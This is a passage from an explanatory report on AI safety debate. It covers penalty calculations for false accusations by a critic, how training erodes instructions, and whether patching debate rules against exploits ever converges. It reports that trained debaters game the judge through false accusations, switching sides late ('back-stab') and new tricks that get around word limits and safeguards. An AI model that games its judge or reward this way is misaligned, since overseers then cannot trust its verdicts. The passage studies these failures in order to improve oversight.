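| 2% of the time | 0.07 | 0.02 | None needed |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8.50 |

This critic would lose 95% of the time anyway, so it risks little by making a false accusation. The threat of losing the debate deters it only if the judge believes fewer than 5% of such accusations. A human debater might also fear for his reputation, but an AI debater in training can lose only its reward.

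The organizer can set a fine of any size, but it also falls on honest critics whom the judge wrongly disbelieves, so too large a fine discourages true accusations. Suppose the judge believes 80% of true accusations, and a critic who finds a real error but keeps quiet still wins 5% of the time. If a win is worth 1 and the fine is 0.36, reporting the error is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.36, or about 0.73. With a fine of 8.50, reporting is worth −0.90, which is less than the 0.05 the critic can expect from keeping quiet. Reporting is the better choice only if the fine is below (0.8 − 0.05) / 0.2 = 3.75.

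A fine can therefore deter false accusations without deterring true ones only if the judge believes true accusations more often. Training can narrow this difference by making false accusations more convincing. If the judge came to believe 80% of false accusations, as well as 80% of true ones, any fine large enough to deter the false ones would also deter the true ones.

The proposer could also abuse the penalty in the 2026 proposal. If the proposer gains whenever the judge agrees that a critique is baseless, it has an incentive to call every critique baseless, including sound ones. The rules would also have to penalize the proposer for false accusations, and the judge would have to determine whether the proposer or the critic was lying. The researchers have not published a test of the penalty.

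### Rules in the instructions and rules in the reward

Instructing the critic not to make false accusations may not be enough, because in experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training overrode instructions that conflicted with winning.

Training can gradually teach a model to break an instruction that it usually follows. Suppose a critic follows the instruction in 95% of debates. The competition mathematics runs used eight debates on each of 64 problems at every training step. The chance that at least one of eight critics breaks the rule is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so about 22 of the 64 problems would have at least one violation. If violations win more often, the algorithm reinforces them, and the next step contains more of them.

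The researchers therefore think of instructions to the debaters as setting where training starts. The order of speeches and the judge's criteria for choosing a winner determine how the debaters change from there, and the influence of the starting point may fade in longer runs. Instructions matter more when the models are not trained further, because nothing then rewards breaking them.

A rule in the reward also has to measure the right thing. A deduction for each harsh word would teach critics to make the same false claims politely. Training does not weaken the judge's own instructions, because it does not change the judge, but the debaters can still learn to get around them, as the model that invented a policy did.

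### Whether patching ever ends

Organizers usually add a rule after a debater finds a way to exploit the judge. Researchers disagree about whether adding rules this way leads to a sound format or only to new exploits.

Many of the failures may come from a few fixable faults in the format. The competition mathematics researchers blamed their format for the denunciations. Besides the penalty for baseless critiques, they suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer wait for the proposer to finish before changing sides, which would end the back-stab in its original form. In the work of Kenton and colleagues, one rule, a word limit, did much to control the critic. Debate also has an advantage over a fixed grader, because an opponent in training can learn to expose a new trick before any organizer has written a rule against it.

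The pessimistic view is that a debater under enough pressure will always find another trick. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote safeguards after their early runs, but these did not prevent a more elaborate trick. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' work also found new tactics under its word limit. The competition mathematics researchers say it is unclear whether patching can produce a robust format or leaves them playing "whack-a-mole" with subtler failures.

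The evidence so far suggests a difference between banning specific tricks and changing the debate's structure or rewards. A ban doesn't remove the incentive to use a trick, so training can still produce a version that the rule's description misses. Changing who speaks when, or what earns a reward, can remove the opportunity altogether, but it may create a different one. For example, when debaters give their final statements simultaneously, neither can answer the other's.

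Patching may not be worth continuing even if it converges. Suppose the first exploit lowers accuracy by 8 points, each patch halves the damage, and each patch also lowers accuracy by 1 point because it hinders honest speakers. The total loss is 8 points with no patches, 5 with one, 4 with two or three, and 4.5 with four. To find out when to stop, researchers would have to retrain the debaters after each patch and measure accuracy on questions with known answers. None of the experiments described here has done this over a long series of patches.
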